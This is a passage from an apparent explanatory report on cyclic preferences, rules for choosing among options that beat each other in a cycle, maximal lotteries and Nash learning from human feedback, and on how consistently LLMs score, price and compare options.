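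Huemer also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers. From outcome 7 onwards, each pain lasts longer than the universe has existed, and nobody has a clear idea what that would be like. But this is a reason to doubt most of the steps as well as the comparison between the first and last outcomes, so it doesn't show which judgment is wrong. It also can't explain Mr. S.'s cycle, where the salaries differ by only $1,000. The similarity shortcut could explain both cases.

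Some apparent cycles disappear when the options are described more fully. In an example of Broome's, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Staying at home is really two options, one cowardly and one not, and his preferences over the four options contain no cycle. Davidson and colleagues use the same method when someone's values change over time, treating an option before the change as different from the same option after it.

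If this method treated every difference in circumstances as creating a new option, no set of choices could be irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore counts two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. A person could rationally prefer an outcome because it avoids cowardice, but not merely because the alternative was Rome. The disagreement with Temkin is then about which differences a person may rationally care about.

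### Patterns that resemble a cycle

The arguments above concern one person's settled preferences. A majority can produce a cycle even when no individual has cyclic preferences, as the ten laptop buyers do. Rabinowicz shows that people with consistent preferences can still lose money together. A wife prefers option 2 to option 1 and option 1 to option 3, and her husband prefers option 3 to option 2. They own option 1 jointly, and each can trade without the other's consent. The wife pays to swap 1 for 2, the husband pays to swap 2 for 3, and the wife pays to swap 3 for 1. Neither spouse has irrational preferences. The problem is how they make decisions, so telling either of them to change their mind would not fix it.

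A majority of criteria is different, because one person may use it to decide what they prefer. Rabinowicz describes 100 options ranked on 100 criteria so that each option beats the one before it on 99 criteria, and the first beats the last on 99. Someone who always prefers the option that wins on most criteria would have cyclic preferences here and be open to the money pump. The mistake may be in the counting rule, which ignores how much an option wins by on each criterion.

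Indifference can also fail to carry over from one pair to the next. Luce gave a well-known example in 1956. A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. Luce called this pattern a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a score *s*, and the person prefers *x* to *y* only if

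*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*) > δ

where δ is the smallest difference the person notices. Smaller differences produce indifference. Strict preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle, so one score per option still represents them, together with the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues consider this kind of indifference a mistake if the person takes it to mean that neighbouring cups are equally good. That person would accept 400 even swaps that lead from the best cup to the worst. To be rational, they must accept that some neighbouring cups differ in value, even if they can't taste the difference.

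Unnoticed differences can produce a real preference cycle when a person compares options on several criteria. Rabinowicz discusses George Schumm's example of a person choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Suppose we rate each ball's shade from 1 to 3 and the person notices only two-point differences.

| Box | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
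| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The person sees no difference in red or green between the first and second boxes but notices that the second has a nicer blue, so they prefer the second. They prefer the third to the second for its green, and the first to the third for its red. Each preference rests on a real difference but ignores two smaller ones. Each box's ratings add up to 6, so someone who could see all the differences and gave the colours equal weight would be indifferent between the boxes.

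Two options are incomparable for a person who neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Davidson and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. A more practical case is a renter who can't decide between a city flat and a country cottage. If the renter were exactly indifferent, $10 off the cottage's rent would lead them to choose it. If the two homes are incomparable, the renter may remain undecided even after the discount, despite clearly preferring the cheaper cottage to the same cottage at full price.

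An adviser that doesn't allow "undecided" as an answer can mistake this for a cycle. The renter might pick the cottage over the flat, the flat over the cheaper cottage, and the cheaper cottage over the cottage at full price, but only the last answer expresses a preference. A money pump is also less effective here. The renter could swap the cheaper cottage for the flat and then the flat for the cottage at full price, but their preferences don't require either swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs a more elaborate pump and concludes that incomparability is irrational too, but this argument needs more assumptions than the one against cycles.

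Semiorders and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases a small improvement may leave a person undecided. An adviser can tell them apart by improving each option in turn by an amount the person clearly notices. In a semiorder, at least one of these improvements must settle the choice, because the options' scores differ by at most δ and raising the higher one by more than δ puts it more than δ ahead. If neither improvement settles the choice, the options are incomparable.

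### Advising someone whose preferences cycle

If cycles are always mistakes, Mr. S. should give up one of his three preferences, but the money pump doesn't show which one. Reversing any of them gives a consistent ranking, and each of the three rankings puts a different job first. An adviser that reversed one preference would be choosing his career for him. It could instead ask what each promotion is worth to him in salary. His first two preferences imply that each promotion is worth more than $500, and the third implies that both together are worth less than $1,000. Seeing this, Mr. S. may realise that he has overvalued one of the promotions or undervalued the extra salary.

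The adviser should first ask what changed between the comparisons. Davidson and colleagues say they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices. His answer might also reveal that one job title covers two different options, as with the man who was afraid of looking like a coward. The adviser should ask this whatever its view of cycles, because it would be wrong to press Mr. S. to give up a preference if his preferences were never really cyclic.

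If Temkin is right, some cycles will remain after all these questions, and the adviser should respect them. But Mr. S. still has to take one job. Davidson and colleagues thought that his cycle made a rational choice impossible, but Rabinowicz points out that a preference between two options needn't determine the choice from a longer list. He calls a cycle benign if some option is still worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* similarly argues that there are several ways to identify the best outcome in a spectrum, whether or not betterness is transitive.

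Whichever view is right, the adviser should show Mr. S. all three jobs together. The department head's scheme works because Mr. S. chooses between only two jobs at a time. An adviser that kept suggesting upgrades could steer him the same way without charging anything. Starting from the assistant professorship, he would end up an associate professor after one suggestion and a full professor after two, with the same preferences in both cases.

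## Which option should be recommended when comparisons form a cycle?

Mr. S. has to take one job, and the office has to buy one model of laptop. In a cycle, any option the adviser recommends will lose a head-to-head comparison with another option, so the adviser needs a rule for deciding which loss to accept. Some procedures apply such a rule without anyone noticing.

### Knockouts

An adviser could run a knockout, comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the next. For the three laptops, which one wins depends on which pair the adviser compares first.

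| First comparison | Second comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

If three laptops form a cycle and the winner of the first comparison faces the third laptop, the one that sat out the first comparison always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the recommendation, so an adviser that follows the order on a shop's website lets the shop choose. Sorting methods such as Heapsort have a similar problem because they rely on transitivity, which a cycle violates.

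With a fourth laptop, a knockout can even pick an option that everyone considers worse than another. Suppose laptop D is a slightly worse version of C, and all ten people rank it directly below C. D still beats A by six to four. If the adviser starts with B against C, B wins, then A beats B, and D beats A. The adviser recommends D, although all ten people prefer C. In any cycle, if each option is followed into the knockout by the one that beats it, the last to enter wins.

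A knockout picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, since that option wins every comparison. The adviser can check whether the final winner is a Condorcet winner by comparing it with every option it hasn't yet met. If it loses to any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, and the adviser needs another rule.

### Rules that use every comparison

Copeland's rule counts how many opponents each option beats. Each laptop beats one and loses to one, so all three tie. The rule ignores margins of victory, which is reasonable only if a 51% win should count as much as a unanimous one.

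The Borda score ranks A first, with an average share of 55%. Reward models produce the same ranking when every pair is compared equally often. The score gives equal weight to a win over any option, even one nobody would choose.

Another rule picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A's only loss is 6–4, while B and C each have a 7–3 loss, so A wins again. This rule assumes that the strongest objection to an option matters most. But it can recommend an option that loses every comparison. For example, if three laptops form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one, and a fourth loses to all three by 55% to 45%, the rule picks the fourth.

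Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgments. The ten people make 30 judgments about the three pairs. The ranking (A, B, C) agrees with 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 of them. The rankings (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) agree with 16 each, and the other three agree with 14 or fewer. This rule suits options that have one correct order. If every judgment has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the pair, Kemeny's ranking is the one that makes the judgments most probable.

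Ranked pairs goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. It keeps A over B and B over C, then drops C over A, so it also ranks the laptops A, B, C. The rule is based on the assumption that the narrowest result in a cycle is the least trustworthy. *p-orderings* (2025) shows how this rule is related to Kemeny's. Suppose a ranking receives a penalty for each majority result it overrules, equal to that result's margin raised to a power *p*. The ranking with the smallest total penalty is Kemeny's when *p* is 1 and the ranked-pairs ranking when *p* is large enough.

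The difference matters when the list contains duplicates. Suppose a shop lists laptop C in three finishes. Putting A first overrules three 6–4 results, with a total margin of 6, while putting B first overrules only A's 7–3 win, with a margin of 4. Kemeny's rule now recommends B, but ranked pairs still recommends A, because it never overrules one large margin to preserve several small ones.

The top cycle is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. For the laptops, it contains all three. An adviser who uses it claims less than with any of the other rules, because it only excludes options, but it can exclude too few. If the shop adds D, the top cycle includes D too, even though everyone prefers C to D. When no pair is tied, the top cycle is exactly the set of options that could win a knockout in some order.

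### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules has a fault, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some fault is unavoidable. With at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent group ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y (unanimity).
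- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Independence requires the rule to settle each pair using only the votes on that pair. For the laptops, following the majority on each pair produces a cycle, which isn't a ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that no other way of settling pairs separately guarantees a ranking, unless the rule ignores unanimity or lets one person decide.

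| Rule | Result for the laptops | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | cycle | consistent group ranking |
| Copeland | three-way tie | independence |
| Borda | A | independence |
| Smallest worst defeat | A | independence and unanimity |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | independence |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | independence |
| Top cycle | all three | independence and unanimity |

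The smallest-worst-defeat rule violates unanimity only when ranking options below first place. If everyone gives the same ranking, every option except the first loses to it unanimously, so the rule ties all the options below first. The top cycle also violates unanimity, because it ties C with D.

A rule that gives up independence can change its recommendation when an option it didn't recommend is removed. If laptop B sells out, C beats A by six to four, so every rule in the table that recommended A now recommends C, although nobody has changed their mind about either laptop. Whether this is a fault depends on what the comparisons mean. If the laptops have a true order and the judgments are noisy, then A's win over B and B's win over C are evidence that A is better than C, and an adviser should use it. If the ten people simply want different things, it is harder to justify letting their views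 on B decide between A and C.

### The maximal lottery

The adviser could also choose at random. Suppose two rival advisers each name a laptop without knowing the other's choice, and the ten people vote between the two. Each adviser's score is the number of votes for their laptop minus the number for the other, so the game is zero-sum. An adviser who always names A loses to a rival who names C, and always naming B or C has the same problem. The best strategy is therefore to name A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* that the rival can't exploit.

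If the rival names A, the adviser loses by 4 votes when naming B and wins by 2 when naming C. The average results against the three laptops are

- against A: −4*b* + 2*c*
- against B: 4*a* − 4*c*
- against C: −2*a* + 4*b*

The game is the same for both advisers, so neither can guarantee an average above zero. Setting all three lines to zero gives *c* = 2*b* and *a* = *c*, so the probabilities are 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. We can check this with shares of votes, counting a laptop against itself as 50%.

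| Rival's laptop | Average share of votes for the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 50% |
| B | 0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 50% |
| C | 0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 50% |

No laptop or other lottery beats the lottery on average, so it is a maximal lottery. If both advisers use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Fishburn studied it systematically in 1984. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that a maximal lottery always exists and is unique for almost all sets of margins. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, it puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise spreads it over at least three options.

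### Its properties

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that choosing maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two offices would each accept the same lottery, they still accept it after they merge. The rule satisfies this because merging averages the margins, and a lottery that loses to nothing in either office can't lose on average. Composition-consistency means that near-copies of an option split its share without changing the other options' shares. For example, if the shop lists C in three finishes, the finishes together still get 40%.

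No rule that picks options without using chance has both properties. Borda has the first, so it lacks the second, which is why it is so sensitive to duplicates. The original proof treated the population as a continuous mix of opinions. Brandl and Brandt's *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extended it to a finite number of voters.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that maximal lotteries also satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions, including independence. This independence only guarantees that removing an option with zero probability, such as D, leaves the lottery unchanged. If B sells out, A's probability falls from 40% to 0% and C's rises from 40% to 100%, so the lottery doesn't avoid the reversal that affects the other rules.

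Oddly, the lottery can also lower an option's probability when that option becomes more popular. Suppose one of the three people who rank the laptops C, A, B had instead ranked them C, B, A. A would then beat B by only six to four, and the lottery would be 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. If that person came to prefer A to B, A's probability would fall to 40%. Because A would beat B by more, a smaller probability of A would be enough to keep B from beating the lottery on average.

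Small changes in the comparisons can also change the lottery a lot. As C's lead over A shrinks, the lottery approaches an even split between A and C, but as soon as A takes the lead, A gets all the probability. In the office, if just two people switch from C to A, A's probability rises from 40% to 100%. If the results came from an LLM judge's ten answers per pair, chance alone could easily produce that change.

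### Training a language model to play the game

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so developers can train it towards a maximal lottery. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a question and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. The language model then learns to write answers that the preference model favours over an opponent's.

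Suppose the model starts by naming each laptop a third of the time, and its opponent is a copy of itself. A wins 53% of its comparisons with the copy, B 50% and C 47%, so the first step of training makes A more likely, in line with the Borda order. But as the copy names A more often, C starts to win more, and then B does. The probabilities of naming A, B and C can keep circling around 40%, 20% and 40% without settling, even though their averages over time approach those values.

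To make the model itself settle, Munos and colleagues used an opponent that mixes the current model with the one from the start of training. In each round, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

(the mixture's probability of *y*) × e^(η × P(*y* beats the mixture))

where η sets the size of the step. They proved that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. However, this is the equilibrium of a modified game that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, so it need not be the maximal lottery.

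Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with PaLM 2 Large, an LLM from 2023, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to a model trained by ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. It preferred the version trained against only a copy of itself in 48.9%, and the version trained against only the starting model in 14.8%. The researchers warn that this doesn't show their method is better than RLHF, because their method used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality.

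Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model playing against itself is enough to find the maximal lottery, because the game is the same for both sides. In self-play preference optimisation, their method, the model produces several outputs, and each output's reward is its share of wins against the others. In a test with three groups of people whose preferences formed a cycle over three options, self-play found the maximal lottery almost exactly, whereas training with a reward model usually chose a single option. Most of their other tests used simulated robots. When they added random errors to the comparisons, self-play did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others.

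Maura-Rivero and colleagues repeated their colour tests with this method. Unlike the model trained with a reward model, the self-play model answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was on the list. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time. They also proved that Nash learning leads to the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. The method worked in these tests, but giving one-word answers to simulated voters is much simpler than giving real advice.

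Later work has focused on making training stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed a correction. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved fast convergence to the original equilibrium, without the penalty, if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. The three laptops meet this condition, but adding D breaks it. Most such analyses also assume that the preference probabilities are fixed and known, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, but a developer must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons.

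### Groups that want different things

A maximal lottery protects minorities less than its randomness suggests. If 51% of people prefer X to Y and there are no other options, it always picks X. A small change in the population can also greatly change the lottery's probabilities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models, in which English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both others and Spanish-speaking users have cyclic preferences. With the example's margins, the lottery always picks model 1 if 51% of users speak English, but only about half the time if 49% do.

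A robust lottery maximises the worst result over a range of possible populations. In a test on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, which guarded against any mix of languages, spread its probability over four models, adding DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. It did better for the worst-served group on votes held out from the calculation, but modestly worse for the best-served groups. It is useful for deciding which models belong in the top tier, but an adviser that knows a user's language could use the results for that language.

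Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim instead to give each option a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, but they do set upper limits on them. Only four people prefer A to C, so at most four can rank A first. In general, an option's first-place share can't exceed its lowest share of wins against any other option. Their rule, population-proportional alignment, makes the probabilities proportional to these limits.

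For the laptops, the limits are 40% for A, 30% for B and 30% for C. They add up to 100%, so they must equal the true first-place shares, and the rule recovers the three groups' sizes exactly. Usually the limits add up to more than 100%, and the match is only approximate.

Such a rule can't always pick a Condorcet winner, because that would leave no probability for anyone else's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the option with the highest limit. At the extreme of this setting, the rule becomes the smallest-worst-defeat rule and picks A.

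In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the basic rule gave each film a probability of being recommended that was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, on average over repeated trials. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning, both of which gave no probability to some people's favourites. The differences between the methods were much smaller in a test with a language model and real prompts.

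### Advising one person once

The case for a maximal lottery depends on a rival trying to beat it, but someone who asks an adviser once which laptop to buy has no such rival. Suppose this person is equally likely to have the tastes of any of the ten buyers.

| What the adviser does | Person gets their favourite | Person gets their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Names A | 40% | 30% |
| Uses the maximal lottery | 34% | 34% |
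| Uses the proportional lottery | 34% | 33% |
| Asks one comparison, then recommends | 70% | 0% |
| Shows all three and lets the person choose | 100% | 0% |

Recommending A is better than either lottery on both counts. Randomising also makes the advice hard to explain, and a person who asked again might get a different answer. Randomising makes more sense when an adviser serves many people and wants, for example, to avoid sending every renter to the same flat, or when a group makes the same choice repeatedly and wants each faction to win sometimes.

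Asking a question helps much more than choosing a better lottery. Suppose the adviser asks whether the person prefers A or C. If the answer is A, the person belongs to the group that ranks the laptops A, B, C. If the answer is C, the person belongs to one of the other two groups, one of which ranks C first and the other second. A question about what the person wants may settle the matter completely. If the first group cares most about weight, the second about battery life and the third about price, the adviser could ask which matters most and recommend the matching laptop.

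*Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on assistants that ask clarifying questions, used a format that suits this purpose. Each question offered two answers and described a benefit and a drawback of each. Two researchers checked that the answer to each question could change the recommendation, which is a good test of whether a question is worth asking.

An adviser that serves a group may have to ask many more questions when the list of options is long. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) considers an adviser that asks voters one at a time for their next-best option. If its rule always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, any method of choosing the questions will sometimes ask far more than the minimum needed to prove who won. In the worst case, the ratio of questions asked to that minimum grows at least in proportion to the number of options.

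If the person doesn't want to answer questions, the adviser can show the tied options together and name the criterion that favours each: A for weight, B for battery life, C for price. This discloses the disagreement but leaves the person to compare the options, which they may have wanted the adviser to do. The top cycle can also be too long to show, and it may include options like D, which everyone considers worse than another available option. The options with positive probability in the maximal lottery make a better shortlist because they exclude all such options. The adviser can use the lottery to decide what to show without choosing anything at random.

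A short list gives most of the benefit of a long one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies models that offer *k* answers and let the user pick one. Its training method approaches a guarantee that the user's pick beats any single rival answer at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time. With one answer, the guarantee is 50%, the same as the maximal lottery's. It rises to 67% with two answers, 75% with three and only 91% with ten. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because a rival could draw its answer from the same distribution, and each of the *k* + 1 answers would then be equally likely to be the user's favourite.

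If the adviser has to recommend one laptop without asking questions, or the person's own preferences still form a cycle after the questions, A is the most defensible choice, because Borda, smallest worst defeat, Kemeny and ranked pairs all select it despite their different assumptions. The adviser should add that six of the ten buyers preferred C to A. When these rules disagree, the adviser has to decide which assumption fits the case, such as that the options have a correct order or that people have different tastes.

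## Do scores and comparisons agree, and which is more reliable?

The rules for choosing among the three laptops used only comparisons. If an adviser also gave A an 8, B a 7 and C a 6, then C's win over A would be a score–comparison conflict, in which the lower-scored option wins the direct comparison. People also produce these conflicts with only two options, where no cycle is possible.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

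In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, such as these two.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot, and 127 of the 173 did this in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who name a price start from the amount they could win, which is also in dollars, and then adjust too little for the chance of losing. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear, partly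 by using real money, but it persisted.

A reversal of this kind could be a hidden cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If the prices are accurate, the person's preferences are circular: they prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices. In most of the others, people had priced the long shot higher than a sum they chose over it. The main cause was therefore that people valued the bets differently when pricing than when choosing.

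### One option at a time or side by side

Scores and comparisons also differ in how many options the judge sees. The psychologist Christopher Hsee isolated this difference in 1996 using two second-hand music dictionaries. He asked people what they would pay, showing some of them both dictionaries and others only one.

| Entries | Condition | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
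|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 | torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

Everyone stated a price, so a difference between pricing and choosing can't explain this reversal. Hsee argues that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When the dictionaries are side by side, people can see that one has twice as many entries, and the cover matters less. Similarly, a buyer might give a low score to a laptop with a scratched lid and a 70-watt-hour battery, but prefer it to a spotless laptop with a 40-watt-hour battery when comparing the two.

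Side-by-side judgments aren't always better. In 2004, Hsee and Jiao Zhang described a "distinction bias", in which people comparing options overestimate how much a difference will matter once they have only one of them. A shopper may pay more for the slightly sharper of two screens and never notice the difference at home.

### Six LLMs price the same offers in two ways

Ford and colleagues tested whether an LLM's maximum prices for single items agree with its direct comparisons of two offers. They wrote three short customer descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, such as a flight customer who wants short trips but still cares about the price. Six LLMs answered 300 questions 15 times each. Each question was a separate request, so no LLM could adjust an answer to match its earlier ones.

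One test checks whether prices given for each option separately agree with a direct comparison. In the earlier example, the maximum price was $1,800 for a flat listed at $1,500 and $1,900 for one listed at $1,700, which made the second offer $100 worse than the first. Suppose an LLM gives those maximum prices but rates the second offer $50 better when shown both. The two methods then differ by $150 and favour different flats.

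Another test checks whether a direct comparison of two offers agrees with an indirect one through a third. If an adviser judges flat B to be $50 better than flat A, and flat C to be $80 better than B, it should judge C to be $130 better than A. Log-odds have to satisfy the same condition around a loop.

Ford and colleagues counted a disagreement when the difference between two estimates was statistically clear. They counted a reversal only when the single prices clearly favoured one offer and the direct comparison clearly favoured the other.

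| LLM | Single prices disagree with direct comparison | Preferred offer reverses | Route disagrees with direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

GPT-5.5's single prices disagreed with its direct comparisons in 40 of 48 tests, but only one disagreement reversed which offer it preferred. An adviser that only picks the better of two offers would therefore usually give the same answer with either method. The disagreements would matter much more often if the adviser used the dollar amounts, for example to decide whether a better flat is worth a higher rent.

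The researchers also found the set of values, one per item, that best fit all the answers at once, by minimising the average squared difference between each answer and what the values imply. They reported the square root of that average as the misfit. In the example of the two flats, the best values are $1,750 and $1,950. These make the two offers equally good and miss each of the three answers by $50, so the misfit is $50.

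The average misfit was 2% to 5% of the typical price for flights, 2% to 6% for apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel figures are high partly because of the design. There were only three types of room, so three values had to account for 23 answers, while flights had 19 values for 38 answers. The hotel questions also included odd offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

For five of the LLMs, the researchers could rule out a single list of values in all nine combinations of product and customer. For Qwen, they could do so in only four, but this doesn't show that Qwen was more consistent. Its misfit for flights was about the same as Llama's, yet its single prices clearly disagreed with its direct comparisons in only 5 of 18 flight tests, compared with 15 of 18 for Llama. Qwen's answers were probably noisier, which makes real disagreements harder to detect.

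Small errors can also add up along a route. In another experiment, the researchers divided a change in one feature, such as an apartment's floor area, into 2 to 16 steps. On average, the total differed from the direct answer by 0.5% to 8.3% of the price with two steps and by 10.5% to 36.2% with 16, depending on the LLM. The experiment used only four routes, but it suggests that an adviser shouldn't estimate the difference between two distant options by adding up many small comparisons.

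None of these results shows which answer serves the user better. The customers were invented, so nobody could say what they would pay, and a sentence about wanting short flights is compatible with many prices. The assumption that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price can also fail for someone with a fixed budget. People's stated prices change with the wording of a question too. Ford and colleagues propose asking people and LLMs the same questions to learn whether LLMs are less consistent than the people they advise and which kind of question better captures what those people want.

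### Coarse scales and tied verdicts

Conflicts are also common when LLMs judge text. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges score answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in about 10,800 pairs. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie. Scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

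These figures include conflicts in which the lower-scored answer did not win. Wang and colleagues count a conflict if two answers both score 4 but one wins the comparison, or if they score 4 and 3 but tie in the comparison. The 23.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often the lower-scored answer won.

They attribute most of the conflicts to the coarse scale. Suppose a judge is 60% likely to give one answer a 4 and 40% likely to give it a 5, while a second answer is 60% likely to get a 4 and 40% likely to get a 3. If the adviser records only the most likely score, both answers get a 4. If it records the average, the first gets 4.4 and the second gets 3.6. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one, so developers who have access to those probabilities can calculate the average without asking the model again.

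Taking the average reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts from 23.3% to 17.1%. Using a 100-point scale instead reduced them to 17.9%, and doing both reduced them to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, doing both reduced conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6%.

Part of this improvement may come from having fewer tied scores. If 20 of 100 pairs have equal scores but a clear winner in the comparison, adding a tiny random number to every score would put the winner ahead in about ten of them. This would reduce the conflicts by ten percentage points without adding any information. Some evidence suggests that the averages contain more information, but the gain is modest. On the 100-point scale, the new score was closer than the old one to a score checked by people in 54.5% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and in 52% to 56% for the other judges.

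All of these judges are now old, and newer models aren't necessarily more consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for reasoning, had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge, although one model is weak evidence for that.

### Scores that look accurate but choose badly

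An adviser that writes several drafts and shows the user the best one needs scores that rank the drafts of the same text correctly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with GPT-5 as the judge and 5,000 questions with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which might seem good enough. The study then measured how much the choices improved:

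recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

Recovery is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between questions. Some questions got poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 gave all of those answers low scores. That raised the overall correlation but didn't help GPT-5 choose among the four answers to one question. Within a single question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. Across five other judges, rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% but had almost no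 effect on recovery.

The study then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly.

| Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, with a tie counting as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When two answers had equal scores but unequal quality, direct comparison identified the better one 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but both formats were tested on the same pairs.

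The advantage of comparisons is less certain with four answers. Combining the available comparisons for each question raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no question had all six. In a stricter test, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, and the study accounted for the number of tokens (pieces of text) each format used. Comparisons then did worse than scores with both judges.

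The choice of judge mattered as much as the format. On the same 500 questions, choosing by scores alone gave a recovery of 69.4% with GPT-5.2, 47.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B. A developer whose judge gives too many ties could therefore change the judge instead of the format.

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found even more crowded scores in a related data set. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85 out of 1. Sood concludes that LLM judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring them. But the study compared answers by subtracting their scores, so it doesn't test direct comparison. In the 26 untied pairs of answers to the same question, the better answer had the higher score 22 times. The scores were right in all 18 pairs where one answer came from a model set up to be unhelpful, but in only four of the other eight, which is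 no better than chance.

### Length, tone and other distractions

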